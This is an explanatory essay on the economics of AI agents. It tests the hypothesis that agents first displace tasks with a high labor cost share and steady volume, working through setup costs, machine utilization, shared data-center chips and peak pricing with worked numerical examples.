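# Which tasks AI agents displace first, judged by labor cost share and utilization

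## What does the hypothesis claim?

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, happens piecemeal. Machines took over threshing in the nineteenth century and telephone switching in the twentieth, but people still cut hair. Economists have long asked what decides the order, and the question has come back with AI agents: which tasks will people lose to them first? Agents are AI models that carry out a task of many steps by themselves, using software tools such as a web browser or a company database. For example, an agent can read an insurance claim, look up the policy, work out the payment and draft the letter.

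The hypothesis is that AI agents displace people first from tasks where labor makes up most of the cost and there is enough steady work to keep the agents in use. Tasks that fail either condition follow later, even if AI can already do them.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a similar view, in which automation happens in two phases. The first and more disruptive phase covers tasks that are already economically attractive to automate with today's technology. The remaining tasks will be automated only once new business models emerge or the cost of AI falls sharply.

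### A claims office and a workshop

In an insurer's claims office, twenty clerks might process the same form all day. Their pay is nearly the whole cost of the task, and new forms arrive constantly. In a joinery workshop, a joiner might spend four hours a week designing a one-off fitting and cutting a trial piece to check the design. The hardwood and saw time cost about as much as the joiner's pay, and next week's fitting will have little in common with this one.

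Suppose the insurer's twenty clerks each cost $50,000 a year, or $1 million in total, while the workshop pays $30 an hour for four hours of work a week, or about $6,200 a year. Suppose also that getting an AI agent to work reliably costs $50,000 in either place, ignoring running costs. If the insurer no longer needed the clerks, it would recover the $50,000 in under three weeks, while the workshop would need eight years. Under the hypothesis, agents would therefore displace the office's work early and the workshop's late. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast from a model of AI development costs, in which economies of scale favor large firms with standardized tasks over small firms with complex, varied work.

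### Tasks, agents and costs

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The usual catalogue of tasks is O*NET, a U.S. Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations, by Li and colleagues' count. The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of choice. For example, O*NET treats teaching economics as a single task of economists, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which models how wages respond as AI advances, divides it into planning, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and many other tasks.

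The choice between tasks and jobs matters because labor's share of cost is measured for a task, but workers who are laid off lose whole jobs. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that firms also consider the whole job. Fitting AI into an organization is costly, so a firm has more reason to pay for it when the job consists of few tasks and AI could do all of them.

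An agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, lists four requirements: the system keeps track of its state across interactions, plans several steps toward a goal, uses outside tools, and proceeds without a person approving each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, applies a rougher test. Given a general goal, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Inference means running a trained AI model to get work from it. Suppliers usually charge for it by the token, which is a piece of a word.

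Displacement means that machines do work that paid people once did, whether the firm lays workers off or stops hiring new ones. With assistance, the person keeps the task and does it faster or better. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a survey of the economics of tasks, gives the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive at drilling, though the worker still does it. A welding robot does the welding instead of the worker. Partial automation falls between the two, with AI doing part of a task and people doing the rest. The hypothesis is about displacement, so heavy use of AI in a task is not enough to confirm it.

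The labor cost share is the fraction of a task's total cost that goes to paying the people who do it. It is easy to confuse with the task wage bill, which is the total pay for the task, in dollars, across a firm or an economy. Flying an airliner has a low labor cost share even though pilots earn high salaries, because fuel and the aircraft make up most of the cost of a flight. Addressing envelopes by hand has a labor cost share close to one, but in most firms its wage bill is tiny.

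The labor cost share is the fraction of a task's cost that could disappear along with the worker's pay. The wage bill shows whether the total saving could repay the setup cost, the amount a firm must spend to automate a task regardless of how often it then does the task. Whether automation pays also depends on the cost ratio, which is AI's running cost for the task divided by the cost of a person doing it.

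Utilization is the share of available hours in which a machine or worker does productive work. It matters most for dedicated capital, which is equipment a firm buys for one use, because a robot arm costs its owner money even when it is idle. Many users share pooled capital, and each pays only for what they use. Agents mostly run on pooled capital. The chips that process claims at ten o'clock can search contracts for a law firm at eleven, and a firm pays nothing for computing in the hours when it isn't using an agent.

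So the second condition cannot carry over unchanged from robots to agents. For an agent, mostly the setup is dedicated to a single task: connecting the agent to the firm's files, writing its instructions, and testing it on real cases. If the task comes up only once a week, the firm has little work over which to spread that cost. Li and colleagues point out that a supplier can sometimes get around this problem by developing an agent once and selling it to every firm with the same task. This helps a small office with a common form more than a workshop whose job is unlike anyone else's.

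Much research on AI and work sets these costs aside and starts from exposure, a rating of whether AI could do or speed up a task, regardless of whether that would be profitable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) asks a language model to estimate the percentage of a worker's time that AI could save on a task, assuming "no cost, regulatory, or organizational barriers". It then asks for a second, lower score that accounts for obstacles at the typical employer, such as inadequate data systems. The first score measures only exposure, so it cannot show which of two equally exposed tasks a firm would choose to automate.

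### Dear labor and idle machines

The first half of the hypothesis goes back to John Hicks, who wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that saves on whatever has become more expensive. In 1962, H. J. Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century American manufacturers had more reason than their British competitors to replace workers with machines because they faced higher wages. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, trace those wages to plentiful farmland, which raised what people could earn in farming, so factories had to pay more to attract workers. The economist Peter Temin objected in 1966 that American interest rates were also higher, so capital may have been even more expensive than labor. Even if he was wrong about America,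 his objection shows that high wages alone do not make a machine worth buying. Acemoglu (2009), who quotes both Hicks and Habakkuk in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, adds that scarce labor encourages new technology if the technology reduces what an additional worker adds to output, as machines that take over workers' tasks tend to do, and discourages it if the technology increases that amount.

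The second half comes from economists who asked why firms leave expensive machines idle for most of the week. Robin Marris interviewed British plant managers and concluded in 1964 that firms choose their hours to keep costs down, whereas the conventional view was that technology fixed those hours. *The Utilization of Capital in Developing Countries* (Winston, 1984) explains that night work spreads the cost of the plant over more output but requires higher wages, so managers weigh the saving against the extra pay. Winston had developed the idea into a formal theory of production in papers published between 1970 and 1974. He illustrates it with a bicycle plant that runs 40 hours a week and a textile mill that runs all 168. Managers may consider both to be at full capacity, though the bicycle plant uses its capital only 24 percent of the time. *A preliminary view of capital utilization* (Betancourt,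 2012) distinguishes this intended idleness from unintended idleness, which results from weak demand, late supplies or breakdowns. It adds that firms cannot store most services, so they must produce them when customers want them and leave equipment idle in between.

Neither line of work addressed the order in which machines take over tasks. Hicks and Habakkuk compared prices across periods and countries, whereas the hypothesis compares tasks within one economy. In Marris's factories, the two conditions conflicted. A plant with much labor and little capital had the least reason to run at night, because the night premium applied to a large wage bill and the saving to a small stock of machines. An AI agent is paid no night premium, so once it needs no operator beside it, the cause of idleness that mattered most to Marris's managers disappears, and the main one left is a shortage of work. High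 labor cost and high utilization can therefore occur together more easily with agents than with factory machines.

### The rival view

The rival view is that tasks fall in the order in which machines become able to do them, whatever the savings. Korinek and Suh give it a formal statement. They rank tasks by complexity, *i*, and assume a threshold, *I*, that marks how complex a task machines can manage at a given time. If *k* is the capital and *ℓ* the labor that a firm puts into a task, the output *y* of that task is

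*y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i)* when *i < I*, and *y(i) = ℓ(i)* when *i ≥ I*.

Either capital or labor can do tasks below the complexity threshold, but only labor can do those above it. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs for the task, and the threshold rises as computing advances. Since capital is equally productive in every task below the threshold, no task offers a larger saving per unit of work than another, and complexity alone determines the order in which tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh adopt this as a simplification for studying wages, not as evidence that savings are irrelevant.

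Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, ranks tasks by how soon he expects AI to automate them. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that formal reasoning has proved easy to build into machines while perception and movement have proved hard. Erdil attributes this to evolution having had far longer to perfect perception and movement than mathematics. He expects AI to automate a task earlier if evolution has done less to improve humans at it and if AI has more data to learn from. That puts software engineering, novels, digital art and the abstract parts of research near the front, and car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons toward the back. Surgeons' high pay does not change their place in the ranking. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever checked whether the paradox is true.

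The two views overlap more than their wording suggests. To estimate how much of past economic growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the tasks firms automate at any moment use, on average, at least as much labor as the tasks still left to people. This resembles the cost hypothesis, but they justify it with Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find hard use a lot of labor and tend to be easy for machines. If they are right, evidence that firms first automate the tasks that use the most labor would fit either view. Their assumption also concerns the amount of labor in a task, which is closer to its wage bill than to its labor cost share. In their model, people do the remaining tasks without capital, so each has a labor cost share of 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti leave the assumption for later work to test.

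Hicks's argument suggests a second overlap. If developers build AI for the tasks where employers spend the most on labor, AI will become capable of those tasks first.

### What evidence would separate them

Comparing the claims office with the workshop cannot separate the effect of cost from that of AI's ability, because a form that never changes is both easier for a machine and cheaper to automate. A fairer test compares tasks that AI does equally well but that differ in cost or volume. It could compare the same form in an office that handles a thousand a day and in one that handles five a week, or two equally automatable tasks, one whose cost is nearly all wages and one whose cost is mostly materials. Earlier displacement in the busy office and in the wage-heavy task would favor the cost hypothesis. So would evidence that people keep doing a task for years after AI could do it, then lose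 it when automation gets cheaper. But large offices also tend to have software staff and tidy records, and may adopt AI early for that reason.

The rival view predicts that AI agents should displace a task soon after they become able to do it, whether the office is busy or quiet. If so, exposure ratings that are kept up to date with AI's abilities would predict the order of displacement about as well alone as they do when combined with labor cost share and volume.

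The hypothesis would be most plainly contradicted if people lost work first in tasks where pay was a small part of the cost, or where the work came irregularly. Very cheap AI would also undermine it. If an agent cost a hundredth of a person's pay in nearly every task, and setup cost little, almost all tasks would be worth automating as soon as AI could do them, so differences in labor cost share would hardly affect the order. The second condition could also fail by itself. If agents ran on pooled computing and needed almost no setup, the workshop could hand over its weekly design as readily as the insurer hands over its forms, even if tasks with a high labor cost share still went first.

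The hypothesis could also be too hard to disprove. A defender can explain any task that stays with people by pointing to a setup cost that nobody has measured, and "firms automate where it pays" is then compatible with any order of displacement. The hypothesis is worth testing only if its defenders rank tasks by labor cost share and volume of work before anyone knows which ones people will lose.

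## How does labor's share of cost affect the decision to automate?

Ranking tasks in advance requires a rule for when a firm switches from people to machines. Most economists use one that Zeira (1998) included in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, a model of why some countries are so much richer than others. In that model, firms adopt inventions that save labor but need more capital only in countries with high productivity, and the decision depends on the wage. Nakamura and Zeira (2018) give the rule in its simplest form in *Automation and Unemployment*, where a firm uses a machine only if the machine's cost for one unit of the task, including interest and wear, is no more than the wage for that unit.

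Jones and Tonetti write the rule so that both machines and people can be better at some tasks than at others. Let *m* be the amount of a task that one unit of capital does in an hour, *h* the amount that one worker does, *r* the hourly cost of the capital and *w* the hourly wage. The firm uses capital when

*m / r ≥ h / w*.

The firm compares how much a worker and the software each produce per dollar. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, or one form for every $3. Software that costs $8 an hour and processes four forms an hour does one for every $2, so the firm uses the software even though it is slower. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, apply the same logic to an economy that keeps creating new tasks in which people have the advantage.

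Labor's share of cost does not appear in the rule. In the basic versions of these models, labor is all of a task's cost before the switch and none of it afterward. Adding materials to the model does not change the rule. If a task needs $50 of paper whoever does it, the $50 cancels out of the comparison. A firm that can switch at no cost will do so as soon as the machine is cheaper than the worker, even if the worker's pay is a tiny part of the task's cost.

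### Low pay with a high labor cost share

The rule includes the wage, which is easy to confuse with the labor cost share. Cleaning an office costs little besides the cleaner's pay, so the labor cost share is close to one. But the pay is low, so a machine has to be very cheap to cost less than the cleaner.

Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, model why automation in recent decades has mostly hit workers in the middle of the pay range. The usual explanation, which they credit to the economist David Autor, is that many manual and abstract tasks depend on knowledge that people cannot put into words, while routine tasks are easier to automate and happen to pay middling wages. Acemoglu and Loebbing add that automation was also most profitable in the middle. In their model, machines take over tasks of medium complexity when low-skill wages are low and capital is expensive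 to use in simple tasks. If the minimum wage is high enough, low-skill labor becomes too expensive, and machines instead take over all tasks below some level of complexity. The model fits the U.S. wage distribution of 1980 and the estimated effects of automation up to 2016 quite well, but they chose its parameters to match those figures, so the fit shows only that profit could have produced the pattern.

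Tasks with the same labor cost share can be far apart in the order of displacement. If a machine does an hour's work for $20, the ratio of machine cost to wage is 0.5 for a worker who earns $40 an hour and 1.33 for one who earns $15. The firm would replace only the better-paid worker, even if pay were 90 percent of the cost of both tasks.

### What a setup cost changes

The discussion so far has assumed that switching to automation costs nothing. In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) assume instead that a firm must pay a fixed cost for each task it automates. For example, a carmaker that wants robots to do its welding must not only buy the robots but also hire engineers to reorganize the plant, redesign some products and program the machines. These integration costs do not grow with the number of cars, and the firm must pay them again for the next process it automates. Hubmer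 and Restrepo note that integrating industrial robots costs far more than buying them.

Once there is a setup cost, the saving has to be large enough to cover it, and labor cost share comes back into the decision. Let *s* be the labor cost share of a task, *C* its total yearly cost, *k* the cost ratio and *F* the yearly setup cost, which is the one-time expense divided by the number of years the system lasts. Automation pays when

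*s × C × (1 − k) > F*.

The first two terms multiplied together are what the firm pays people to do the task. The third term is the fraction of that pay the firm saves by using AI.

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year each on answering customer emails and online advertising. Labor is 90 percent of the email cost but only 30 percent of the advertising cost, because most of the advertising money buys ad space. For each task, AI would cost 40 percent as much as the people (*k* = 0.4), and setup would cost $30,000 a year.

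| | Emails | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the task | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Running cost of AI | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Saving before setup | $54,000 | $18,000 |
| Gain or loss after setup | $24,000 gain | $12,000 loss |

The firm automates the emails but leaves the advertising to people, even though AI can do both equally well and is equally cheap relative to the worker in each. Without a setup cost, the firm would automate both.

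Cheaper AI would not change the decision about advertising. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the firm would save only $30,000, which equals the setup cost. At the assumed cost ratio, automating advertising would save money only if setup cost less than $18,000 a year.

The condition also shows the order in which tasks become worth automating. Suppose AI costs as much as people today and its running cost halves every year. The emails become worth automating when the cost ratio falls to two-thirds, after about seven months. A task of the same size with a labor cost share of 40 percent becomes worth automating when the ratio falls to a quarter, after two years. If the running cost halved every three months instead, the gap would shrink from 17 months to about four. So the faster AI gets cheaper, the less labor cost share affects when a task becomes worth automating, except for tasks like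 the advertising, where setup is the only obstacle.

The decision to automate depends on the firm's wage bill for the task, which is the task's total cost multiplied by labor's share of it. A company that spent $300,000 a year on advertising, with the same 30 percent labor cost share, would pay its staff $90,000 for the work and gain $24,000 from automating it, just as with the emails. Labor cost share is therefore a good guide when tasks have similar total costs, but a poor one for comparing a small, labor-heavy task with a huge task that needs few people.

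Labor's share would matter regardless of a task's size if setup costs grew in proportion to the task's total cost. If setup took 20 percent of what the firm spends on the task, for example, automation would pay whenever *s* × (1 − *k*) exceeded 0.2. Setup costs could grow this way if larger operations had more kinds of cases to test and more databases to connect. Hubmer and Restrepo assume that setup costs don't grow with scale, since a firm can use the same welding software in every factory.

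Labor's share of cost also matters through competition. Mileni Munari models firms that automate, cut their costs and take customers from their competitors. How far a firm can cut its price depends on the percentage it saves. In the example, automation lowers the cost of the emails by 54 percent and of the advertising by 18 percent, before setup costs. A company that sells email support could therefore undercut its competitors much more than an advertising agency could.

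The condition also treats every cost except pay as fixed. An agent might place ads well enough to get the same results with 20 percent less ad space. That would save another $14,000, bringing the total to $32,000, and the advertising would be worth automating after all. Automating a task with a low labor cost share can therefore be worthwhile if the machine wastes less of the task's other inputs.

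### Evidence that setup costs matter

Hubmer and Restrepo use the U.S. Annual Business Survey, which asked 300,000 firms about their use of robots, dedicated equipment, specialized software and AI between 2016 and 2018. Within narrowly defined industries, the largest 1 percent of firms were 1.71 times as likely to use these technologies as firms somewhat above the middle in size. The ratio was 1.68 for specialized software and 3 for robots. A fixed cost of automating each task would explain this pattern, because a large firm can spread the cost over more work. But large firms may also have better managers or cheaper credit, and the comparison cannot rule out those explanations.

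A second pattern is more persuasive evidence of a fixed cost. Since the 1980s, workers' share of income has fallen steeply in U.S. manufacturing as a whole, but at the median manufacturing firm it rose from 71 to 74 percent. Without a fixed cost of automating, cheaper machines should have lowered the share at nearly every firm. In Hubmer and Restrepo's model, which includes a fixed cost, the largest firms automate and the typical firm does not. They chose the size of the fixed cost to match the survey but did not fit the model to the median firm's labor share. The model still produced a roughly unchanged share at the median firm and a falling share overall.

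A firm's size can also change which tasks it automates first. In a related model by Acemoglu and Loebbing, firms cannot buy part of a machine. Firms operating at a small scale automate tasks of medium complexity, while those operating at a large scale automate the simplest tasks because a whole machine is easier to justify.

### Three quantities with similar names

In most economics papers, "labor share" means the part of income that goes to workers. Hubmer and Restrepo report that this share fell in the U.S. from 62 percent in the 1980s to 55 percent in 2012, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that automation always lowers it. This income share is a result of automation, so it cannot explain which tasks firms automate first.

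Three other quantities can affect the order. The table shows them for the emails and the advertising, assuming the firm spends $2 million a year in total and 10,000 firms are just like it.

| | Emails | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's part of the task's cost | 90% | 30% |
| The task's part of the firm's cost | 5% | 5% |
| Wage bill across all 10,000 firms | $900 million | $300 million |

The hypothesis is about labor's share of a task's cost, which doesn't necessarily rise with the total wage bill. If 100,000 firms bought advertising in the same way, the wage bill for advertising would be $3 billion, more than three times the wage bill for emails, but labor would still be only 30 percent of the cost of advertising.

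In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti assume that "expensive tasks with a high cost share are more likely to be automated". They use "cost share" to mean roughly the task's share of the firm's cost. Their mathematics uses the fraction of a whole sector's labor that goes into each task. If machines already do 60 of a sector's 100 tasks and 1,000 workers do the other 40, those 40 tasks employ an average of 25 workers each. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated employ at least 25 workers each, on average.

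Jones and Tonetti calculate that in U.S. private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. The calculation assumes the order in which tasks are automated, so it isn't evidence for that order.

### Weak links

Expensive tasks should go first partly because of weak links. A production process has weak links when doing more of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another. For example, an insurer that reads claims instantly but takes a month to approve payments still takes a month to pay. Economists measure how easily tasks can stand in for one another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tasks are weak links when σ is below one, and Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.5.

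When tasks are weak links, the ones people do badly cost the most in labor. In the model, the labor a firm puts into a task is proportional to *h*^(σ − 1), where *h* is again a worker's output. Suppose people are only a quarter as productive at one task as at another. If σ is 0.5, the firm cannot do without the slow task, so it puts twice as much labor into it as into the other. If σ is 2, the firm can rely on other tasks instead and puts in only a quarter as much. If Moravec's paradox holds, the tasks people do badly are also easy for machines, which is why Jones and Tonetti expect firms to automate them next.

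They acknowledge that the argument weakens if tasks differ in importance. A task can take a lot of labor because the firm needs a lot of it done, even if people do it very well. In that case, we can't tell from its labor cost whether a machine could do it easily.

With weak links, automating a task also lowers its share of total cost and raises the share of the tasks that remain. Suppose an insurer spends $60 to read and assess a claim and $40 to speak to the customer. If AI cuts the $60 to $6, the calls rise from 40 percent of the total to 87 percent. Computers show the same pattern across the economy. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures the share of U.S. business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent at its peak around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because the price of computing fell faster than its use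 grew.

The insurer still pays $40 a claim for its calls, so automating them would save just as much per claim as before. It has more reason to automate them only if cheaper processing brings in more claims, and with them more calls. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a task that stays with people in this way. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

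### Where inventors aim

A firm buying automation considers its own wage bill for a task, but a developer selling an agent to every firm with that task considers the wage bill across the economy. At a cost ratio of 0.4, the 10,000 firms in the example could together save $540 million a year on emails and $180 million on advertising, before setup costs. A developer with money for only one product has more to gain from emails. If 100,000 firms bought ads instead of 10,000, it would choose advertising, even though labor is a small part of the cost of advertising.

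People invent more where an invention earns more, which economists call directed innovation. In *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2016) build this idea into a model of economic growth in which machines replace low-skill workers. There is little automation while low-skill wages are low. As the economy grows, these wages rise, automation increases, and labor's share of national income falls. Nakamura and Zeira explain a related feedback in Zeira's model. Automating some tasks gives workers in the remaining tasks more capital to work with, which raises their wages and makes further automation worthwhile.

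If innovation works this way for AI, the cost hypothesis and the rival view overlap, as Hicks's argument suggested. Developers would first have collected training data, built software connections and paid for testing for the tasks with large wage bills. Comparing only tasks that AI does equally well would miss this effect and could make labor costs look less important than they are.

The effect is probably weaker for AI agents than for a machine with one use. A welding robot can't do accounting, but training a general language model to write software also produces a model that can answer emails. The order in which such a model acquires abilities depends partly on what text and feedback are available. Wage bills should have more influence on the later work of turning the model into a reliable agent for a specific task, because developers have to pay for that work task by task.

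### Labor-heavy because machines have failed

The main objection to using labor cost share as a predictor is that a high share may mean a task is hard to automate. Barbers' pay is most of the cost of a haircut because two centuries of machinery have hardly changed how hair is cut. The tasks that are still labor-heavy are largely the ones machines have been bad at. On this view, a high share shows how much a firm would gain if automation worked, but not how easy automation would be.

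If AI costs 20 percent more than a person, the cost ratio *k* is 1.2 and automation loses money. On a task that costs $100,000 a year, it loses $6,000 with a labor cost share of 30 percent and $18,000 with a share of 90 percent, before any setup cost. A high share therefore makes the loss from automation larger until the machine is cheaper than the worker. If labor-heavy tasks also tend to have high cost ratios, ranking tasks by labor cost share alone could nearly reverse the true order.

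Jones and Tonetti's sector data show that a high labor share can coincide with slow automation. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. Of the five sectors they study individually, retail trade paid the largest share of its income to labor, 80 percent on average, and lost the smallest fraction of its remaining tasks to machines, 1.6 percent a year. Computer manufacturing paid 59 percent to labor and lost 4.2 percent a year. Income share is only a rough substitute for the labor cost share of tasks, and five sectors are too few to establish a pattern. Causation may also run the other way, since slow automation is one reason a sector keeps paying so much of its income to labor.

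Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, partly explains why firms automate work that takes a lot of labor. People are slow at arithmetic and at searching long documents, so firms once spent heavily on clerks to do both, and both proved easy for machines. Haircuts, nursing and cleaning also employ many people, but they are hard to automate because people do them well and machines do them badly.

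The objection is weaker when a new technology removes an old obstacle. For decades, office software could not interpret a letter written in a customer's own words, so the task stayed labor-heavy and insurers kept paying clerks to do it. Language models largely removed that difficulty while the clerks were still on the payroll. Many other office tasks were in the same position, and a firm with few engineers could set up agents for only some of them at a time. It would have reason to start with the tasks that saved the most after setup costs. Among tasks of similar size and cost ratio, those are the ones with the highest labor cost share. If machines instead become able to do tasks one at a time, no such backlog builds up, and firms mostly automate tasks in the order that machines become able to do them.

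## How much does it matter that a machine is kept busy?

Ranking tasks by what a firm pays people to do them leaves out the cost of the machine that would replace them. When a firm owns the machine, the cost of each unit of output depends on how many hours a year the machine has work to do.

### The cost of dedicated capital

Most of the cost of owning a machine does not depend on use. The owner pays interest on the purchase price, pays for upkeep, and loses part of the price each year as the machine wears out or becomes outdated. Accountants turn the price into a yearly cost that covers both interest and wear by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor,

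*d / (1 − (1 + d)^−n)*,

where *d* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years the machine lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the economics of AI, uses a factor of 0.24 for AI servers. At that rate a $125,000 machine costs $30,000 a year in interest and wear. With another $10,000 for upkeep, the total is $40,000.

Let *A* be this yearly cost, *T* the hours the machine works in a year and *q* the units it makes in an hour. Each unit then costs

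*A / (T × q)*.

Suppose the $40,000 machine makes 10 units an hour, and a worker's unit costs $1.50.

| Hours in use per year | Share of all hours | Machine's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 23% | $2.00 |
| 2,667 | 30% | $1.50 |
| 4,000 | 46% | $1.00 |
| 6,000 | 68% | $0.67 |

The machine breaks even at about 2,667 hours, a third more than one full-time shift. A workshop with only enough orders for one shift should keep its worker, and one that can run three shifts should buy the machine, even though both face the same wage and equipment.

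Extra hours lower the cost per unit most when the machine runs few hours. Going from 2,000 hours to 4,000 cuts the cost of each unit by $1, and the next 2,000 hours cut it by only 33 cents. Expensive labor can also make up for idle time. If the worker's cost per unit were $6, the machine would break even at 667 hours a year, or about 13 hours a week. So the two conditions in the hypothesis are partly substitutes, and a task that does poorly on one can still be worth automating.

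Some costs grow with use, such as electricity and parts that wear out. If these came to 30 cents a unit, the machine would save only $1.20 on each unit before its fixed cost, and break-even would rise to 3,333 hours.

### Night shifts

A machine that needs an operator can run longer hours only if someone agrees to work them too. Shapiro (1996) puts the extra pay for night work at 25 percent or more. Suppose the $40,000 machine needs an operator who earns $40,000 a year on the day shift, and the manufacturer wants to double its output. It could buy a second machine and hire a second day operator, or hire a night operator for the first machine. The second machine would cost $40,000 a year and a 25 percent night premium would cost $10,000, so night work is cheaper. If the machine cost only $8,000 a year, buying a second one would be cheaper, even though both would sit idle at night.

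This is the trade-off Winston described, and it has shifted over time. Foss (1985), in *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, estimates that American factories ran about 25 percent more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929, while people's working week got shorter. Oil refineries and steelworks ran around the clock throughout the period, while makers of clothes and shoes typically ran one shift. Foss attributes the longer hours mainly to a rise in capital per worker. Betancourt (2012), in *Empirical implementation*, part of a study with Christopher Clague, lists four major influences on shift work: how capital-intensive production is, how easily capital and labor replace each other, economies of scale, and the extra pay for late shifts.

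The hypothesis is hard to test because, as these studies show, firms with expensive machines look for ways to keep them busy. Long hours at automated plants may therefore be a result of automation and not the reason for it. A fair test would have to measure how much work was available before the firm bought the machine. Betancourt treats the number of shifts and the amount of capital as a single decision that a firm makes before it builds the plant. A firm that expects little work can therefore plan for a smaller machine, if one is available.

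Foss found that companies ran large computers for very long hours because the machines were expensive. He estimated that the average weekly hours of office equipment more than doubled between 1948 and 1976. After small computers arrived, the incentive to keep computers busy mostly disappeared.

### Sharing the chips

AI has made computers expensive again, but most firms that use agents do not own the computers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and estimates a total of about $8.5 billion a year, 60 percent of it for servers. The bank Bernstein similarly estimates that computing hardware accounts for $3.4 million of the $5.9 million up-front cost of each rack of servers, according to *How much does a GW of data center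 capacity actually cost* (2025).

The owner therefore saves very little when the chips are idle. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion. If the data center did half as much work, each unit of work would cost almost twice as much. Epoch AI assumes 71 percent utilization, the average of four estimates, to calculate electricity bills. That figure measures the share of its power capacity that a data center draws, but chips can draw power without doing much paid work.

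A chip can do more paying work if it runs many users' requests at the same time, which is called batching. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. With batching, they can use the same reading for every request in the batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* approximates the time for each step as the time needed to move the data or the time needed to do the calculations, whichever is longer.

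Suppose reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and the calculations take 0.1 milliseconds per user. A server with one user produces one token every 10 milliseconds. With 100 users it produces 100 tokens in the same time. If the server costs $90 an hour, a million tokens cost $250 with one user and $2.50 with 100. Beyond 100 users the calculations take longer than the reading, so everyone's text arrives more slowly and the cost per token stops falling. Memory also limits the number of users, because the chips must store a working record of each user's text. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, notes that long conversations strain this memory.

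A joinery workshop that bought its own server for one design a week would pay for a machine that sat idle most of the week. Even when the server ran, it would process a batch of one, leaving much of its capacity unused.

Providers also gain from having many customers who need the chips at different times. Suppose 100 firms each need a server 10 percent of the time, at unrelated moments. If each firm buys its own, the servers are busy 10 percent of the time. If the firms share, they need ten servers on average, and 19 are enough about 99.8 percent of the time. With 19 servers, utilization is 53 percent. With 10,000 firms, 1,090 servers are enough about as often, and utilization reaches 92 percent. Agents make sharing more valuable because their demand is uneven. SemiAnalysis, for example, describes sessions in which one agent launches several short-lived helpers at once.

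The moments have to be unrelated, though. If all 100 firms want their server at ten in the morning, sharing saves nothing.

### Who pays for idle chips

Providers deal with busy hours by charging more for them, or by charging less for work that can wait. Google's *Flex inference*, a guide for developers, lists a 50 percent discount for requests run on spare off-peak capacity, with a target wait of one to fifteen minutes and no guarantee of service. Work that can wait up to 24 hours gets the same discount. Priority service costs 75 to 100 percent more than the standard rate, so an urgent request can cost four times as much as the same request at the discounted rate. Loher and Harrirou (2026), in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, present the flexible and priority rates as a response to agents, which do some of their work in the background.

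From August 16, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charges $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Under the original plan, described in The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026), one peak period ran from 9 a.m. to noon and another began at 2 p.m., which suggests that office work causes the peaks. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, notes that even the off-peak rate is higher than DeepSeek's previous price, as might be expected when computing is scarce.

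All customers who pay by the token share the cost of idle chips, because the provider has to recover it through its prices. A law firm that sends one contract a week pays the same rate as an insurer that sends a thousand claims an hour, if both send their work at the same time of day and with the same urgency. So the provider's utilization affects how early agents displace people in general, but has little effect on which tasks they displace first.

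Urgency can slightly change the order in which tasks are displaced. If a task has a yearly wage bill of $90,000 and an agent costs 20 percent of that at the standard rate, the firm would save $72,000 a year before setup costs. It would save $81,000 if the work could wait, and between $54,000 and $58,500 if the work needed priority service. With a setup cost of $30,000 a year, automation would pay in all three cases.

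### Volume without regularity

A firm using an agent needs enough cases to cover the setup cost. If a person's work costs $5 a case, the agent costs 50 cents a case and setup costs $30,000 a year, the firm needs about 6,667 cases a year to break even, or 27 each working day. The calculation is similar to the one for the factory machine, but it counts cases instead of hours. The agent costs the same whether or not the cases arrive evenly.

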